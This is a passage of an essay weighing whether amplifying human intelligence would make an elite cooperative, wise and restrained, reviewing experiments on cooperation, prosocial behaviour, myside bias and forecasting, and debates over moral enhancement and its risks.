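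The economist Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in 2008, when he pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Universities with high scores also differ from others in wealth and many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Warwick experiment.

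The higher scorers at Warwick were not obviously kinder. Asked afterwards why they cooperated, they were no more likely than the others to say that it was right or that it made them feel nice. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. In a single round, defecting always gives a player a higher payoff. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, a 2013 paper by Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine, reports an experiment with that result. Other experiments have found either a positive link between intelligence and generosity or no link.

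An amplified elite that still needed everyone else would be like players with many rounds left in a game, where clever players have good reason to keep their bargains. If the elite gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would be more like a player close to the last round, and these experiments give no reason to expect it to hold back.

The Warwick students also did not know each other's scores, whereas people would often know who was amplified. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) had 100 students in Germany play the same game, and showed some of them their own score and roughly what their partner had scored. When higher scorers could see that they were ahead, their odds of opening with cooperation fell by almost 80 per cent (about 12 percentage points in probability). The effect grew with the gap in scores. Their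 partners earned less as a result of the reduced cooperation.

Another 330 students played a game in which two players must agree on one of two outcomes, each better for one of them. When the stakes were fairly equal, higher scorers who knew they were ahead pushed harder for the outcome they preferred. When conceding meant getting much less, the higher scorers gave way instead. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that the lower scorers had become less willing to concede. The gaps between these students were small compared with those that strong amplification would create.

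### Giving and voting

Records of behaviour outside the laboratory are more encouraging. Elinder and Erixson (2025) matched the test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men who had enlisted for military service, with official data on charitable gifts, voting and ownership of environmentally friendly cars. A 2023 draft, *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, reports how much each behaviour increases per standard deviation of test score (15 IQ points).

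| Behaviour | All men | Within pairs of twins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Twins grow up in the same home and share many of their genes, so comparing them is a better guide to the effect of intelligence. The comparison is also closer to the choice parents make in embryo selection. If the pattern held for a gain of 30 IQ points, the child would be about one and a half times as likely to give to charity.

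But these are small sacrifices. A single gift of 200 kronor (about $20) in four years was enough to count as giving. Someone who donates to charity and votes in every election may still be unwilling to give up power.

### Bias

Restraint also requires people to notice when the evidence is against their own plans. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side. Keith Stanovich and Richard West told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. When the car was American instead, only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent students were just as biased as the rest.

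In 2007 Stanovich and West reported two larger experiments, with 1,484 students in all. In one comparison, smokers and non-smokers judged a factual claim about the harm done by smoking. Stanovich and West made eight such comparisons and found very little evidence that more intelligent students were less biased towards their own group.

Intelligence helps much more with other errors. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a long test of rational thinking, which covers skills such as reasoning about probability and interpreting scientific evidence. Scores on the test correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. Clever people therefore tend to reason better in general, but may lose much of this advantage when they want a particular answer.

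Dan Kahan and colleagues suggested that ability can make bias worse. They divided 1,111 Americans into groups and showed some of them the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, though at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see that the users had done worse.

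The rest of the 1,111 participants saw the same figures presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. These participants were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate. Kahan concluded that people with more ability use it to protect the beliefs of their political group.

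A 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues, with methods fixed in advance, gave that conclusion little support. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. Intelligence probably doesn't make people more partisan, but the results of Stanovich and West suggest that it doesn't make them much less partisan either.

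Forecasts are a more direct test of judgement, because they can be checked against what happens. In 2025 the economist Chris Dawson compared older English people's estimates of how long they would live with official life tables. People in the bottom 2.5 per cent for IQ made errors more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5 per cent.

Among people who already forecast well, intelligence seems to matter less. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. He reported that the ordinary volunteers scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70 per cent of the population, and the best forecasters higher than about 80 per cent. On the normal curve, those figures correspond to IQs of about 108 and 113. The best forecasters were also unusually willing to question and revise their own views.

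### People far above today's range

These results all come from the ordinary range of ability, so they apply best to weak amplification and to average people who gain 30 points. The top band of the Swedish test began at an IQ of 126, so Elinder and Erixson could not tell whether men at 160 behaved differently from men at 130. Above 126, the trend could continue, level off or reverse.

Studies of exceptionally gifted people have mostly measured success. Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 320 Americans who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. By 38, about 44 per cent had doctorates, and many held senior posts in universities, companies and law firms. This is good evidence that very high ability leads to influence, but the researchers did not set out to measure whether these people used it well.

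Amplified people might also have unusual childhoods. Their parents may have paid a great deal for a clever child, and other people may admire, resent or fear them. In the German experiment, seeing a score on a screen made students less cooperative within a single session. The Warwick students also earned only about £20 each, and people who keep a bargain for that amount may break one when far more is at stake.

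Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein would catch their own rationalisations. Nobody has met such people, so there is no direct evidence. The work on myside bias counts somewhat against this hope, because extra intelligence has done little to reduce the kind of error Yudkowsky and Soares most want to eliminate, at least in the range psychologists can study.

### Strategic judgement

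One commenter doubted that intelligence brings strategic judgement, because almost none of the 11 million people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk and even very obvious strategic arguments about AI took a long time to appear in writing. If intelligence adds little to strategic judgement, the commenter warned, amplification could easily make matters worse by creating more and harder problems.

Another commenter pointed out that 11 million is probably too many, because test makers set the average score of 100 using people in rich, healthy countries. Revised estimates in the same discussion ran from 1 million to 7.5 million. The share of these people who work on AI risk would still be tiny.

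Benson-Tilsen suggests that other traits may multiply the gains from intelligence. Alignment research also takes patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas. If a person's contribution is the product of intelligence and these traits, doubling intelligence doubles the contribution of someone who has the traits, adds nothing for someone who has none of them, and doubles the damage done by someone reckless. Benson-Tilsen also considers the less hopeful possibility that a person's weakest trait limits their contribution and that extra intelligence can't raise that limit.

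Having more gifted people would bring some benefit even if the typical one was no wiser than before. If one very gifted person in 1,000 works on AI risk, ten times as many gifted people would mean ten times as many working on it. But the number who build AI would presumably grow tenfold too. The balance would change only if amplified people chose differently from today's gifted people. This is why Benson-Tilsen expects that influencing other traits, through good parenting or possibly genes, would also be very valuable, as would a healthy intellectual community for the children to grow up in.

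### Raising judgement and concern for others

Another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay wanted a "WQ" test, a wisdom counterpart to the IQ test, and guessed that wisdom is easier to teach than intelligence but harder to raise with drugs or genes. The first half of this guess has some support. In Tetlock's tournament, less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. Such training is cheap and works on adults, though it may do little for people who do not want to know they are wrong.

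Concern for others is harder to measure than intelligence. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of how personality relates to behaviour in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The average correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, and a trait with a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how people play. Many personality tests also rely on what people say about themselves, so people can claim to be kinder than they are, whereas they can't fake solving a hard puzzle.

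Genetic selection for a trait is weak when the trait is poorly measured. If a polygenic score explained 1 per cent of the variance in kindness, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise kindness by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The best published score for IQ would give a gain of about four tenths. Parents may not want even the small gain in kindness, because many of the benefits of a kinder child go to strangers, while a cleverer child benefits the family that pays for the selection.

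Drugs have been disappointing. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting with money. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people in 2020 and found no overall effect. Persson and Savulescu think that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in both. They therefore expect that biomedical methods could in principle strengthen these traits, but admit that such methods are not imminent and may well arrive too late.

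Persson and Savulescu want these methods because people often don't do what they know is right. Harris thought that reasoning and education could defeat racism. Persson and Savulescu replied that people who know racism is false may still feel hostile to outsiders, and that this hostility can break out when resources are scarce. In a later paper, Persson adds that common-sense morality evolved in small societies with primitive technology, and that a morality suited to a global society would require much more of people.

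Harris worried mainly that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to choose whether to do what they know is good. Persson and Savulescu answered that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and nobody thinks those people are less free because they find cruelty unthinkable. This is a good reply for someone who chooses the treatment, but it is less convincing for someone who is forced to have it.

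It would be hard to prevent mass murder with such a treatment without forcing people to take it. Even if the treatment worked perfectly and 90 per cent of people accepted it, the number of would-be mass murderers would fall by less than 90 per cent if they were the least willing to take it, as they probably would be. A voluntary programme could therefore make most people kinder while hardly reducing the danger that Persson and Savulescu fear most.

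A compulsory programme would give great power to whoever ran it. In *Better living through chemistry* (2014), the philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses an imaginary "God machine" that intervenes only when someone decides to do something immoral. He argues that even people who never triggered it might be unfree, because they would live under the power of those who controlled it. He thinks any real technology for shaping people's behaviour is much more likely to be used for ill than for good.

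A government might also choose the wrong virtues. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that the human sense of justice evolved largely for members of one's own group, and that morality has ties to warfare. A treatment that strengthened loyalty and self-sacrifice without extending their benefits to more people would make better soldiers. A state with a lead in amplification might find that kind of moral enhancement the most attractive.
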